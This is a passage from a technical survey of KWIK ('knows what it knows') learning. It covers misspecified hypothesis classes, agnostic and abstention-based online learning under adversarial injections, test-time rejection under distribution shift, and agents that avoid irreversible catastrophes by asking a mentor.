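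Without the limit, a learner with the wrong hypothesis class could keep a KWIK-Rmax agent exploring or the union algorithm answering ⊥ forever.

One could drop the limit on ⊥ answers and have a learner answer ⊥ forever once the data contradict its class. That would be more cautious, but the learner would no longer meet the KWIK definition, and proofs that rely on the limit would not apply. The change would also help only if the data contradicted the class.

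### When the data can expose a wrong class

An empty version space would show that the hypothesis class is wrong, but under the KWIK protocol, enumeration's version space can't become empty when outputs are yes-or-no. The learner sees a label only after it outputs ⊥, which it does only when some remaining hypotheses predict "yes" and others "no". Whichever label it sees, at least one hypothesis agrees with it.

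The learner therefore never finds out that its hypothesis class is wrong in the case of the faulty cold-store alarm, which falls silent above 8 degrees. In the model of Sayedi and colleagues, the learner sees every label, so the silence at 9 degrees would rule out all the remaining thresholds, but only after the learner had wrongly answered "noise".

The safeguard works better when there are more than two possible outputs. Consider a learner that predicts the distance to an unknown point c on the number line. It observes a distance of 2 at the input 2, so c must be 0 or 4. These candidates predict distances of 8 and 4 at the input 8, so the learner answers ⊥. If the observed distance is 1, it eliminates both candidates, which shows that the hypothesis class is wrong before the learner has made a mistake.

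With linear functions, the learner lacks even this protection. The noise-free learner for n weights collects outputs for n linearly independent inputs, and some weight vector fits those outputs whatever they are. Only an output at a linear combination of the stored inputs could contradict the class, but the learner predicts the outputs at those inputs and never observes them. A perfect fit to its own data is therefore no evidence that the class is right.

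When there is more data than is needed to fit a formula, a poor fit can reveal that the truth lies outside the hypothesis class. Rocha and colleagues repeated their formula search without the sine operator, which the right formula needs. The search returned a wrong formula with no warning, but that formula's mean squared error on the training data was about 0.02, compared with about 10⁻³² for the right one, so anyone who checked the fit would have noticed the problem. The check works here because there are 1,200 noise-free points and the formulas have few adjustable parts.

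*Are all models wrong?* (2025) studies when random data can give confidence that every function in a class has some error, if nothing is known about the distribution. If the class is flexible enough to fit all n data points perfectly, its lowest error on the data is zero, as it would also be if some function in the class had no error. Whether any method can still detect this error then depends on the details of the class, at least if the class can't also fit data sets with many more than n² points.

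### Agnostic KWIK learning

If the data might not reveal that the hypothesis class is wrong, one can assume from the start that it is somewhat wrong. Szita and Szepesvári (2011) relaxed the KWIK definition in this way in *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning*. An agnostic learner doesn't assume that its class contains the truth. Their definition allows for approximation error, the error that remains even with the best hypothesis in the class.

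A simple case shows what this involves. Suppose that some hypothesis in a finite class is within D of the true output on every input, that the learner knows D, and that there is no noise. The learner can adapt enumeration as follows:

- It keeps every hypothesis that is within D of all the outputs observed so far. The best hypothesis always survives.
- If the surviving predictions for an input span at most 2D, it answers with the midpoint of that span. The midpoint is within D of the best hypothesis, which is within D of the truth, so the answer is off by at most 2D.
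- If they span more than 2D, it answers ⊥. The observed output can't be within D of both the highest and the lowest prediction, so it eliminates at least one hypothesis.

This learner answers ⊥ at most |H| − 1 times, the same bound as for ordinary enumeration, which it reduces to when D = 0. So for a finite class, having the truth outside the class makes the answers less accurate but leaves the general bound unchanged.

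Infinite classes can fare much worse. Take f(x) = θx again, with inputs between 0 and 1, weights between −1 and 1, and D = 0.001. If the class contained the truth, one ⊥ on any nonzero input would reveal θ. But when the truth may lie up to D from the class, an observation at x = 0.01 determines θ only to within D/x = 0.1 in either direction. At x = 1, the remaining predictions can then differ by as much as 0.2.

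Suppose the learner must be accurate to within 2D. After an observation at the input x, the surviving predictions at a larger input x′ can span 2D · x′/x, which is more than 2D however small the step from x to x′. An adversary can raise the input by smaller and smaller steps and get a ⊥ every time, so the number of ⊥ answers has no limit. If the learner only has to be accurate to within 3D, the predictions may span up to 4D. The learner then answers ⊥ only if the new input is more than twice as large as any on which it has answered ⊥ before. The predictions for the first input can span 4D only if that input is above 0.002, so at most nine such inputs fit below 1.

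Szita and Szepesvári found that learning under their definition can be substantially slower than standard KWIK learning, even on simple problems. The calculation above shows one way this can happen. In the standard setting, a learner can extrapolate from a single small input because the outputs fit the class exactly. With approximation error, the outputs may no longer fit exactly, and extrapolation magnifies the remaining uncertainty.

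The same rule would have prevented the error of 998. On inputs from 0 to 1,000, the function min(x, 2) is within D = 2 of the hypothesis θ = 0. After observing an output of 1 at the input 1, the agnostic learner can conclude only that θ is between −1 and 3. At 1,000 these weights give predictions from −1,000 to 3,000, so it answers ⊥ and observes 2, which narrows θ to between 0 and 0.004. From then on it can answer every input up to 1,000 to within 4. But the true outputs all lie between 0 and 2, so always answering 1 would be more accurate. Allowing for approximation error makes the learner cautious, but straight lines still describe this function poorly. The learner must also be given D in advance, and if D is too small, the guarantee fails just as it does for ordinary KWIK learning.

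Szita and Szepesvári's other main result is that an efficient agnostic model learner still leads to an efficient reinforcement-learning algorithm, but the agent's policy will generally not be as good, because exploration cannot remove an error that comes from the hypothesis class itself. As in the analysis of KWIK-Rmax, an error in the transition model can reduce the agent's expected return by up to about V_max/(1 − γ) times its size. An approximation error of 0.001 could therefore reduce the return by about 0.1 out of a maximum of 10 when γ = 0.9, but by about 10 out of a maximum of 100 when γ = 0.99.

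The result also depends on an efficient model learner existing. *Agnostic Q-learning with Function Approximation in Deterministic Systems* (2020) describes a related case where efficiency is impossible. There the agent approximates the value of each action directly, as a linear function of d features. If the approximation error is at least on the order of √(poly(H)/d), where H is the planning horizon and poly(H) is some polynomial in H, any algorithm needs exponentially many trajectories to find a near-optimal policy, even in a deterministic environment. For a fixed horizon, this threshold falls as d grows, so a small error can be enough when there are many features.

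In *Agnostic System Identification* (2012), an agent learns a model from a class that may not contain the real system, and plans with that model. The agent is given a distribution of states and actions that already covers what good policies would encounter. This avoids part of the difficulty, because the agent doesn't have to work out where its model is unreliable in order to explore. Relying on such a distribution can be reasonable if, for example, an expert has demonstrated the task, but it gives up KWIK's aim of having the learner recognize where it needs data.

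### Exceptions to a yes-or-no rule

For yes-or-no outputs, Zhang and Chaudhuri measure a hypothesis's error by counting the inputs on which it is wrong, because it makes little sense to say that it is off by a small amount everywhere. They assume that the true function differs from some hypothesis in the class on at most l inputs, and ask how many mistakes a learner must risk if it can answer ⊥ only a limited number of times.

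Even with a single hypothesis in the class, a learner may need to be allowed l mistakes to keep its number of ⊥ answers finite. Suppose the hypothesis is "every part is sound", and up to l parts in an endless series may be faulty. This is the inspector's problem from the previous section, with the faulty parts now treated as exceptions to the hypothesis. An adversary shows one new part after another and makes every guess of "sound" or "faulty" wrong. When the inspector answers ⊥, the part is sound, so the adversary doesn't use up an exception. If the inspector may make only k mistakes, with k less than l, then after k mistakes at least one more part could still be faulty, so the inspector has to answer ⊥ on every new part from then on.

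For infinite classes, the number of unavoidable mistakes can be higher. Zhang and Chaudhuri prove that for some classes with Littlestone dimension d, any deterministic learner with a limited number of ⊥ answers can be forced to make at least l + d mistakes, where l is the number of exceptions allowed. One such class consists of the rules with at most d faulty parts, because allowing l exceptions to those rules is the same as allowing l + d faulty parts. The same lower bounds hold for the expected number of mistakes of a randomized learner.

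A KWIK learner is not allowed to make any mistakes, so one exception (l = 1) is enough to make it fail. If that exception can occur anywhere in an endless series, the learner must either answer ⊥ forever or risk being wrong.

Learners that may make more mistakes can do better. For a finite class H and k ≥ l, Zhang and Chaudhuri prove that a learner can keep the number of ⊥ answers and mistakes together to at most

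e(k + 1)|H|^(1/(k+1−l)),

where e ≈ 2.718. It does this by running their optimal algorithm on an enlarged class, which contains every function that differs from some member of H on at most l inputs. The truth is in this enlarged class, so realizability holds again. The table compares this bound with the one from Sayedi and colleagues for a class of 2²⁰ hypotheses that does contain the truth.

| Mistakes allowed (k) | Most ⊥ answers if the class contains the truth | Most ⊥ answers and mistakes together with up to 3 exceptions |
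|---|---|---|
| 2 | 304 | No limit, if there are infinitely many inputs |
| 3 | 128 | About 11.4 million |
| 4 | 80 | 13,917 |
| 6 | 50 | 608 |

Three exceptions use up roughly the first three permitted mistakes, and only mistakes permitted beyond those reduce the number of ⊥ answers. The learner also has to know l, because if there are more exceptions than it assumed, the truth is outside the enlarged class too.

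*Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) doesn't limit the number of exceptions. It assigns a penalty to each mistake and each abstention, and it bounds the learner's regret, which is how much the learner's total penalty exceeds that of the best rule available to it. KWIK learning corresponds to an infinite penalty for mistakes, provided the learner sees a label in every round. But when no rule is always right, even the best rule would then have an infinite total penalty, so the comparison only makes sense with finite penalties. A regret bound is also a weaker guarantee than KWIK's. If the best rule is often wrong, the learner can have low regret and often be wrong too, and the bound doesn't indicate which of its answers to trust.

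### Whether a larger class solves the problem

One way to avoid this problem is to choose a class so large that it is bound to contain the truth. *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes a similar argument, that uncertainty about whether the class is right becomes inconsequential if the class is highly expressive. But it adds that such a class leaves more uncertainty about which of its functions is right, particularly where data are sparse. In KWIK learning, this added uncertainty leads to more ⊥ answers.

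Enlarging the hypothesis class even modestly can greatly increase the number of times a learner must answer ⊥. Suppose a learner knows exactly how a device with 20 switches behaves, so it never needs to answer ⊥. If it then allows for a single exception at some unknown setting, it may have to answer ⊥ on all 1,048,576 settings, because any setting it hasn't seen could be the exception. The class of all functions always includes the truth, but a learner that uses it can do no better than memorize the outputs it has seen.

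The sensor example has the same problem. The learner could allow for a ceiling at an unknown height c by using the hypotheses min(θx, c). It would then answer ⊥ at 1,000, observe 2 and avoid the error of 998. But if the outputs are proportional to the inputs, each input larger than all the earlier ones could be the first to reach the ceiling. With inputs of 1, 2, 3 and so on, the learner answers ⊥ every time. Adding the unknown c raises the KWIK bound from 1 to infinity, unless the inputs are limited.

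A larger class may not contain the truth either. The class of polynomials of degree at most 9 is much richer than f(x) = θx, and a learner can determine all ten coefficients by answering ⊥ on ten inputs. But if those inputs all lie between 0 and 2, the only polynomial in the class that fits is f(x) = x, so the learner still answers 1,000 at x = 1,000. It has answered ⊥ ten times instead of once and is still off by 998, because no polynomial levels off at 2 the way the sensor does.

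Adding specific alternatives increases the KWIK bound much less. If an engineer suspects that the sensor's readings stop rising at 2, the union rule can combine the proportional functions with the single function min(x, 2), giving a KWIK bound of 2. After the observation at 1, the two components predict different values for the input 1,000, so the learner answers ⊥, observes 2 and drops the proportional functions. It would still make wrong predictions, again without warning, if the readings stopped rising at 3 and its first two inputs were 1 and 2.5.

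## Guarantees that allow a few errors when most inputs are ordinary

A KWIK bound has to hold even if an adversary picks every input, which is often too pessimistic. In a clinic, for example, most patients resemble earlier ones and only an occasional case is strange. A learner might abstain on the strange cases and still answer nearly all the ordinary ones. Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*, turned this idea into a learning model for yes-or-no outputs.

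Before a run, the adversary fixes the true function, which must be in the hypothesis class, and a probability distribution over inputs. The run then has T rounds. In each round the adversary may inject any input it likes. If it doesn't, the round is ordinary, and the input is a random draw from the distribution. The learner predicts a label or answers ⊥, and in both cases it then sees the true label. It never finds out which inputs the adversary injected. Two costs count against it:

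- **mistakes**, which are wrong predictions on any input, ordinary or injected;
- **abstentions on ordinary inputs**. Abstaining on an injected input is free.

Occasional strange inputs motivated the model, but it doesn't limit how many the adversary can inject. In *Online Learning with Abstentions*, Cortes, DeSalvo and colleagues (2017) instead penalize every abstention and hide the label after it, the reverse of the KWIK protocol.

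*Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the learner sees the label whether it predicts or abstains. A processor can guess which branch of a program will run next and start work on it, or wait until the program has evaluated the condition. A wrong guess wastes work. Waiting slows the program, but that delay matters only for ordinary programs, not for an attacker's.

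### What random inputs change

Suppose the threshold of the cold-store alarm can be any real number from 0 to 10 degrees. An adversary can then force any number of ⊥ answers by choosing readings between the highest one known to leave the alarm silent and the lowest one known to set it off.

Random readings seldom fall in that gap. Among n random readings, only the two nearest the threshold, one on each side, could have labels that the other n − 1 leave undetermined. Each reading is equally likely to be the last of the n, so the learner answers ⊥ on the n-th ordinary reading with probability at most 2/n. Injected readings can only narrow the gap, because their labels are correct. Over a million ordinary readings, the learner makes no mistakes and abstains at most about 28 times in expectation.

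Whether this works for other classes depends on the star number, one of the two quantities that make a KWIK bound large. Goel and colleagues cite an earlier result that the star number must be finite for a learner that is never wrong to keep its share of abstentions on random inputs close to zero in long runs, whatever the distribution. When it is finite, the number of abstentions is at most about the star number times log T. Thresholds have a star number of 2. Random inputs thus remove the abstentions caused by a large threshold dimension, but not those caused by an infinite star number.

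The remaining problem appears with an indicator light that is on only within an unknown band of temperatures. However many readings the learner has seen with the light off, a narrow band could still lie between any two of them. So a learner that must never be wrong has to answer ⊥ on every new reading until it sees the light on, which may never happen.

If the learner may make a mistake, it can find the nearest earlier readings on either side of the new one, predict their label if they agree, and otherwise answer ⊥. With a single band, this rule can be wrong only once, by predicting "off" when the light is on, because that mistake reveals where the band is. The expected number of abstentions on ordinary readings is of order log T, by the same argument as for thresholds. With up to d separate bands, the rule makes at most d mistakes.

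### The algorithm for a known distribution

To extend this to other classes, Goel and colleagues use the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. A class *shatters* a set of inputs if its hypotheses produce every possible pattern of labels on that set. The VC dimension, d, is the size of the largest set the class shatters. Thresholds have a VC dimension of 1, because no threshold gives noise at a lower reading and silence at a higher one. Single bands have a VC dimension of 2. A finite VC dimension is enough for PAC learning, but not for a finite mistake bound or KWIK bound.

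The algorithm requires the learner to know the distribution of ordinary inputs. For a version space V, let the *shattering probability* ρ_k(V) be the probability that V shatters k fresh draws from that distribution. It measures how much V leaves undecided about the labels of ordinary inputs. The learner starts with k = d and does the following in each round.

1. It splits the version space into V₀ and V₁, the hypotheses that label the current input 0 and 1.
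2. If ρ_k(V₀) and ρ_k(V₁) are both at least 0.6 times ρ_k(V), it answers ⊥. Otherwise, it predicts the label whose part has the larger shattering probability.
3. It sees the true label and keeps the matching part.
4. If the shattering probability is now at most T^(−k), it lowers k by 1.

Once k reaches 0, the learner answers only where all the remaining hypotheses agree.

In the example of the light, suppose ordinary temperatures are spread evenly from 0 to 10 degrees. Single bands shatter any two different readings, so ρ₂ starts at 1. Suppose the first input is 1 degree. If the light is on there, the remaining bands shatter two fresh readings only if the readings fall on opposite sides of 1 degree, which has probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. If the light is off, the two readings must fall on the same side, which has probability 0.82. The learner therefore predicts "off", and if it is wrong,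 ρ₂ falls from 1 to 0.18.

Each mistake leaves the learner with the part that has the smaller shattering probability, which is less than 0.6 times the previous probability. At level k, the probability can shrink by this factor only about 2k ln T times before it reaches T^(−k) and the level changes. Summing over the levels gives on the order of d² log T mistakes.

It remains to show that ordinary inputs rarely lead to ⊥. If V₀ and V₁ both shatter the same k inputs, then V shatters those k inputs together with the current one. It follows that

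ρ_k(V₀) + ρ_k(V₁) ≤ ρ_k(V) + (probability that both parts shatter the same k draws).

When the learner answers ⊥, the left side is at least 1.2ρ_k(V), so the last term is at least 0.2ρ_k(V). Averaged over ordinary inputs, the last term is only ρ_(k+1)(V). The chance of abstaining on an ordinary input is therefore at most 5ρ_(k+1)(V)/ρ_k(V). The thresholds for changing levels keep this below 5/T, so the expected number of abstentions is at most about five per level and at most 6d in total, however long the run is.

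Blanchard and colleagues lower the bounds on both mistakes and abstentions on ordinary inputs by combining the levels into one quantity, the sum of β^k ρ_k(V) for k from 0 to d. The learner abstains if both parts keep more than three quarters of this sum. The sum starts at no more than (1 + β)^d and never falls below 1, so the learner makes at most d ln(1 + β)/ln(4/3) mistakes. The chance of abstaining on an ordinary input is at most 2/β. With β = T, d = 10 and a million inputs, the learner makes at most 480 mistakes and abstains on at most two ordinary inputs in expectation, compared with roughly 1,400 and 60 under the earlier bounds.

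A larger β makes abstentions even rarer. With β = 200T, the learner has at least a 99% chance of never abstaining on an ordinary input, and the limit on mistakes rises only to 664.

These mistakes may all occur on injected inputs, and the adversary can choose when to inject them. The learner won't repeat a mistake on the same input, because it sees the correct label afterwards. But the bound limits only the number of mistakes, so it gives no protection if a single mistake would be disastrous.

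Knowing the distribution is also a strong assumption. Edelman and Goel (2026) point out in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* that the 2023 algorithm needs exact answers to questions about the distribution, and that estimating them naively would take T^(O(d)) samples.

### When the distribution is unknown

A learner that doesn't know the distribution can't simply estimate it from past inputs, because an adversary may have injected any of them. Edelman and Goel prove that not knowing the distribution makes learning much harder, even for a class of VC dimension 1. In their class, the inputs are the nodes of a tree, and each hypothesis labels the nodes on one path from the root "yes" and all others "no". No two nodes can be shattered. If some path from the root contains both, the lower one can't be "yes" while the upper one is "no". If no such path contains both, they can't both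 be "yes".

With a million inputs, the adversary divides the run into about 1,000 blocks of 1,000 inputs. In each block, it shows random children of the latest node on the hidden path, only one of which, out of about 1,000, is also on the path. The adversary randomly chooses one block to be ordinary and injects all the others. The blocks look the same to the learner. If it abstains, the abstention has a 1 in 1,000 chance of counting. If it predicts "no", the chance of a mistake is also on the order of 1 in 1,000 until the right child appears, and finding that child doesn't help in the next block. Whatever the learner does, its expected mistakes and ordinary abstentions together are on the order of √T, here 1,000.

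A learner that knew the distribution could recognize the ordinary block and abstain without penalty in all the others. The proof relies on nearly all inputs being injected, so it doesn't show that the penalty is this high when most inputs are ordinary.

*Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026) proves a more general trade-off for a class of VC dimension 1. For any α from 0 to 1, some adversary forces the learner to make at least T^α/32 expected mistakes or at least T^(1−α)/2 expected abstentions on ordinary inputs, where T is the total number of inputs. With α = 2/3 and a million inputs, a learner that keeps its expected abstentions on ordinary inputs below 50 can be forced to make at least 312 expected mistakes. In the case closest to the KWIK requirement, α = 0, a learner with fewer than 1/32 expected mistakes can be forced to abstain on an expected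 half a million ordinary inputs.

Yu and Blanchard also gave the first algorithm that works for every class of finite VC dimension without knowing the distribution. It combines many candidate learners, at least one of which relies only on ordinary inputs. The algorithm requires an *oblivious* adversary, one that fixes its injections before the run. An *adaptive* adversary can react to the learner's answers and to earlier random inputs. As in noisy linear regression, this distinction matters for agents that explore.

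Blanchard and colleagues later closed the gap between the upper and lower bounds for oblivious adversaries. Their learner looks for sets of past inputs whose labels could have been different, in any combination, without contradicting the other labels. In the simplest version, a set of size k adds β^k to a running total, where β is now small. The learner avoids estimating shattering probabilities because an adversary could distort the estimates by injecting many copies of an input whose label the learner already knows. Those copies don't reduce the running total.

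Each new input can raise the total by a factor of at most 1 + β, and each mistake reduces it to at most three quarters of its value. Since the total never falls below 1, the number of mistakes is at most about 3.5βT. The same reasoning as in the threshold example limits abstentions. In any history, there are only about 2d/β inputs on which the learner would abstain if they came last, and the ordinary inputs are equally likely to come in any order. The learner therefore abstains on the i-th ordinary input with probability at most about 2d/(βi).

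Giving older inputs more weight removes a logarithmic factor. For any 0 ≤ α < 1, the refined learner makes on the order of T^α mistakes and is expected to abstain on the order of dT^(1−α) times on ordinary inputs. Blanchard and colleagues prove a matching lower bound, so only constant factors can still be improved. When mistakes and abstentions are balanced, each is of order √(dT). For d = 1 and a million inputs, the refined learner can make up to about 6,900 mistakes, compared with 48 for a learner that knows the distribution.

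The table compares the results, leaving out constant factors. Where the distribution is unknown, it also leaves out logarithmic factors, and the two quantities are roughly balanced.

| Distribution | Class | Adversary | Mistakes | Ordinary abstentions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Any with VC dimension d | Adaptive | d² log T | d | Goel and colleagues |
| Known | Any with VC dimension d | Adaptive | d log T | Constant | Blanchard and colleagues |
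| Unknown | VC dimension 1 | Adaptive | √T | √T | Goel and colleagues |
| Unknown | Half-planes | Adaptive | T^(2/3) | T^(2/3) | Edelman and Goel |
| Unknown | Any with VC dimension d | Oblivious | T^(3/4) | d²T^(3/4) | Yu and Blanchard |
| Unknown | Any with VC dimension d | Oblivious | √(dT) | √(dT) | Blanchard and colleagues |
| Unknown | Linear rules in p dimensions | Adaptive | √T + p⁵ | p⁵√T | Blanchard and colleagues |

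No one yet knows whether such guarantees hold for every class of finite VC dimension against an adaptive adversary when the distribution is unknown. All the results in the table assume realizability and correct labels. Blanchard and colleagues note that computing their quantities would typically take time exponential in d.

A learner could also give a partial answer instead of choosing between one label and ⊥. In *Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025), the learner answers with a set of labels, and the true hypothesis may allow several labels for an input. For example, the laws of physics limit where a car can be a second from now, but its exact position depends on the driver. The learner makes an overconfidence mistake if the observed label isn't in its set, and an underconfidence mistake if its set includes a label that the true hypothesis rules out, so always answering with every label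 doesn't help. Kosoy proves that, up to logarithmic factors, the smallest number of mistakes a learner can guarantee over N rounds is constant, of order √N or of order N, depending on the hypothesis class. In these results, an adversary can choose every input.

### Learning from a fixed training set

A deployed classifier often learns from one labelled training set and receives no labels afterwards. Ideally, it would also learn to reject inputs from any other source, a task called out-of-distribution detection. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Zhen Fang and colleagues study when this is possible. The learner sees only labelled inputs from the original source and must classify those correctly while flagging inputs from unknown classes. They prove that no algorithm can learn this in several broad settings, for example when the two kinds of input can overlap. They also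 identify narrower settings where it can be learned, so a guarantee needs assumptions about which sources can occur as well as about the hypothesis class.

A learner that may abstain has an easier task, because it doesn't have to identify where an input came from. It can predict on a strange input as long as the label is right. But a learner that has only the training set can still fail because of a single error. If a classifier is wrong on one in a million ordinary inputs, an adversary who finds one of those inputs can send it every time, which raises the error rate to 100%.

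Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, deal with this by also giving the learner the unlabeled test inputs before it decides which to reject. Many copies of one input then look suspicious as a group, even if a single copy would not. In their model, called PQ learning, training inputs come from a distribution P and test inputs from an arbitrary distribution Q. The learner outputs a classifier and a set of inputs on which to use it. It must keep two rates low: the share of inputs from Q that it accepts and misclassifies, and the share of inputs from P that it rejects. No useful limit on rejections from Q is possible in general, because Q may have nothing in common with P.

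Their algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows.

1. It picks a hypothesis h that fits the training data.
2. It looks for another hypothesis that agrees with h on all the training inputs but disagrees with it on more than a fraction ε of the test inputs, counting only those it hasn't rejected yet.
3. If it finds one, it rejects every input on which the two disagree and returns to step 2. Otherwise, it stops.

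Each repetition rejects more than a fraction ε of the test inputs, so there are fewer than 1/ε repetitions. When the algorithm stops, h is wrong on at most a fraction ε of the test inputs, because otherwise the true function would be a hypothesis of the kind that step 2 looks for.

Like a KWIK learner, Rejectron compares hypotheses that fit the data, but it ignores disagreements that affect few test inputs. This keeps it from rejecting too much, but it makes some errors as a result. With a million training inputs, a million test inputs and a VC dimension of 10, the theorem allows an ε of about 2%. The guarantee holds even if an adversary who knows h and the training data replaces any of the test inputs. However, such an adversary can include almost 20,000 copies of a single input on which h is wrong, and Rejectron would not have to reject them.

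In general, ε is of order √(d/n) for n training and n test inputs, ignoring logarithms, while ordinary PAC learning achieves d/n. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the slower rate is unavoidable for some classes, so halving the combined rate of errors and rejections can take four times as much data instead of twice as much. They also show that if the best hypothesis is wrong on a fraction η of the inputs from each source, no learner can guarantee a combined rate below the order of √η. For example, an η of 1% may lead to a combined rate on the order of 10%.

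The approach assumes that the correct label for each input is the same in training and testing. Goldwasser and colleagues also warn against using it to make up for unbalanced training data. A face classifier trained mostly on light-skinned people might reject dark-skinned people much more often, which can itself be harmful.

### Accepting or rejecting a whole test set

Rejectron needs a subroutine that finds the hypothesis with the fewest errors on any labelled data set, which is computationally intractable even for some simple classes. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, found efficient algorithms for a coarser task. Their learner sees labelled training inputs and unlabelled test inputs, and it either rejects the whole test set or accepts it and outputs a classifier. Two conditions must hold with high probability:

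- **Soundness.** If the learner accepts, its classifier is wrong on at most a fraction ε of inputs from the test distribution.
- **Completeness.** If the training and test inputs have the same distribution, the learner accepts.

The learner may therefore reject a test set because of a harmless difference. Even if it accepts, all the permitted errors can fall on one kind of input, as with Rejectron.

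Their algorithms assume that the training inputs follow a convenient distribution, such as a Gaussian, but assume nothing about the test inputs. One of them learns a linear rule that answers "yes" on one side of a boundary through the origin. It estimates the direction of the boundary from the training data. Because some uncertainty remains, the possible rules disagree on a thin wedge of inputs and agree everywhere else. The learner applies the KWIK test to the test set as a whole, accepting it only if few of its inputs lie in the wedge.

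The model can be much harder than PAC learning. For convex regions in d-dimensional space with Gaussian inputs, known PAC algorithms take time exponential in roughly √d, but Klivans and colleagues prove that any learner meeting their two conditions needs time exponential in d. (Here d is the number of dimensions.)

Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, prove that deciding whether to reject each input is fundamentally no harder than deciding whether to reject a whole test set when nothing is known about the training or test distribution. They show how to turn any efficient learner that accepts or rejects whole test sets into an efficient PQ learner for the same class. If the original learner rejects a test set, it has detected a difference between the training and test sources, since it would have accepted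 if they were the same. This yields a weak test of whether a single input comes from the training or the test source. The new learner applies such tests repeatedly to divide the inputs into regions. In some regions, the original learner accepts and supplies a classifier. In the others, almost all inputs come from one source, and the new learner rejects the regions that consist almost entirely of test inputs.

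Because of the equivalence, a hardness result for PQ learning also applies to the other model. Without assumptions about the training distribution, learning linear rules in either model is at least as hard as PAC learning DNF formulas (several "and" conditions joined by "or"). No efficient algorithm for PAC learning DNF formulas was known when the paper appeared.

Klivans, Patel and colleagues avoid this difficulty by letting the learner choose inputs and request their labels before it sees the test set. It can then estimate a linear rule accurately enough to be sure of the label of any input far enough from the boundary. It sets those inputs aside, rescales the rest so that some of them are now far from the boundary, and repeats until few training inputs remain. This gives an efficient PQ learner for linear rules that assumes nothing about either distribution.

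## Using "I don't know" for caution where mistakes are irreversible

Suppose a robot stands in thick fog near a cliff. It can stay put and earn a reward of 0.5 per step, or it can step forward. It has never stepped forward here, so its KWIK learners output ⊥ for that action. The ground may continue to a charging station, where the robot would earn 1 per step, or it may end, and the robot would fall and never earn anything again.

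With γ = 0.9, staying put forever is worth 5. KWIK-Rmax gives unknown actions the highest possible value, so it values the forward step at 10 and sends the robot forward. A pessimistic agent could use the same learners but give unknown actions the lowest possible value, 0, and so stay put. This saves the robot if there is a cliff ahead. If there is a charging station ahead, the robot gives up about half the reward it could have had and never finds out, because staying put yields no data about stepping forward.

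Neither agent's learners have made an inaccurate prediction. A ⊥ means only that the data don't determine the outcome, and the designer has to decide how the agent responds. More careful reasoning from the same data wouldn't help. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) describes two environments in which one action keeps earning a reward of 1 and the other leads to a state that earns 0 forever. The environments differ only in which action is which, and the agent can't tell them apart until it acts, so every algorithm does badly in at least one. Kosoy calls a state that does such permanent damage a trap.

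### Why a PAC-MDP bound doesn't protect the robot

KWIK-Rmax keeps its PAC-MDP guarantee even if the robot falls, because a step counts as bad only relative to the best the agent can do from its current state. Stepping off the cliff counts as one bad step. At the bottom every policy is worth 0, so anything the robot does from then on is optimal. A small bound on the number of bad steps therefore doesn't rule out a fatal one.

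Many other guarantees in reinforcement learning have the same gap. Some assume that the environment has no traps, some assume that the agent starts afresh after each episode, and others compare the agent only with the best it could still do from its current state. Kosoy points out that algorithms with this last kind of guarantee eventually enter every trap they encounter, if they work for sufficiently general environments. That is acceptable in a simulator, but not when the agent controls a spaceship or performs surgery.

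The KWIK protocol doesn't specify where the output that follows a ⊥ comes from. KWIK-Rmax gets it by trying the action, but if a mentor who knows the terrain can supply it instead, the robot can learn about the forward step without taking it.

### Demonstrations for an agent that can start again

*Blending Autonomous Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning* (Walsh, Hewlett and Morrison, 2011) combined KWIK learning with a teacher, though its aim was to save the teacher's time. An agent can efficiently learn some things alone, such as how often an action succeeds, but it needs help with others. An agent on its own might need a million tries to open the 20-switch lock, while a teacher can open it in one demonstration.

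Their agent uses learners that may give a limited number of ⊥ answers and make a limited number of mistakes, as in the model of Sayedi and colleagues, but with noisy observations. The agent assumes the maximum reward wherever a learner answers ⊥ and accepts every other prediction as correct. Before each episode, it announces the return it expects. The teacher gives a demonstration only if this return is at least a set margin below that of the teacher's own policy. The number of demonstrations then depends only on mistakes that make the agent undervalue a policy.

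In one experiment, the mixed agent had to stack blocks without knowing its actions' preconditions or how often the actions succeeded. The preconditions were conjunctions of three or four conditions. In nearly all of 30 trials, the agent needed only one demonstration to learn them, and it then learned the probabilities by exploring. An agent with only KWIK learners always expected a high return, so it never got a demonstration and spent exponential time testing possible preconditions. An agent with only mistake-bound learners kept receiving demonstrations for several more episodes to learn probabilities it could have found alone. In another task, the teacher was an expert hunter who ignored the berries along the way. The mixed agent learned to hunt from the teacher and discovered the berries by itself, so its final policy was better than the teacher's.

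This arrangement would fail at the cliff. The robot would report an expected return of about 10, and a teacher who knows that staying is worth 5 would see no need to step in. Walsh and colleagues intend the teacher to "stand back" and let an overconfident student learn from its mistakes, which works because the student can start again in the next episode. An agent that can't start again has to ask before it acts on its optimism.

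### Asking before acting

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that gets only one attempt. In each of T rounds, it sees an input and either acts or asks a mentor, who chooses the action for that input. The payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet, so the product of the payoffs is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in all T rounds. With a payoff of 0.999 in each of 1,000 rounds, that probability is only 37%. The regret, which is the total gap between the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe and the agent's, therefore has to approach zero as T grows; a shrinking average loss per round is not enough. The share of rounds in which the agent asks must also approach zero. The agent never observes the payoffs, because it can see whether a catastrophe happened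 but not how likely it was.

To ask less often, the agent has to reuse advice. Plaut, Zhu and Russell assume that it can do so for similar inputs, which they call local generalization. Let π(x) be the mentor's action for input x, and let μ(x, a) be the payoff of action a. Then for some constant L and any two inputs x and x′,

|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L‖x − x′‖.

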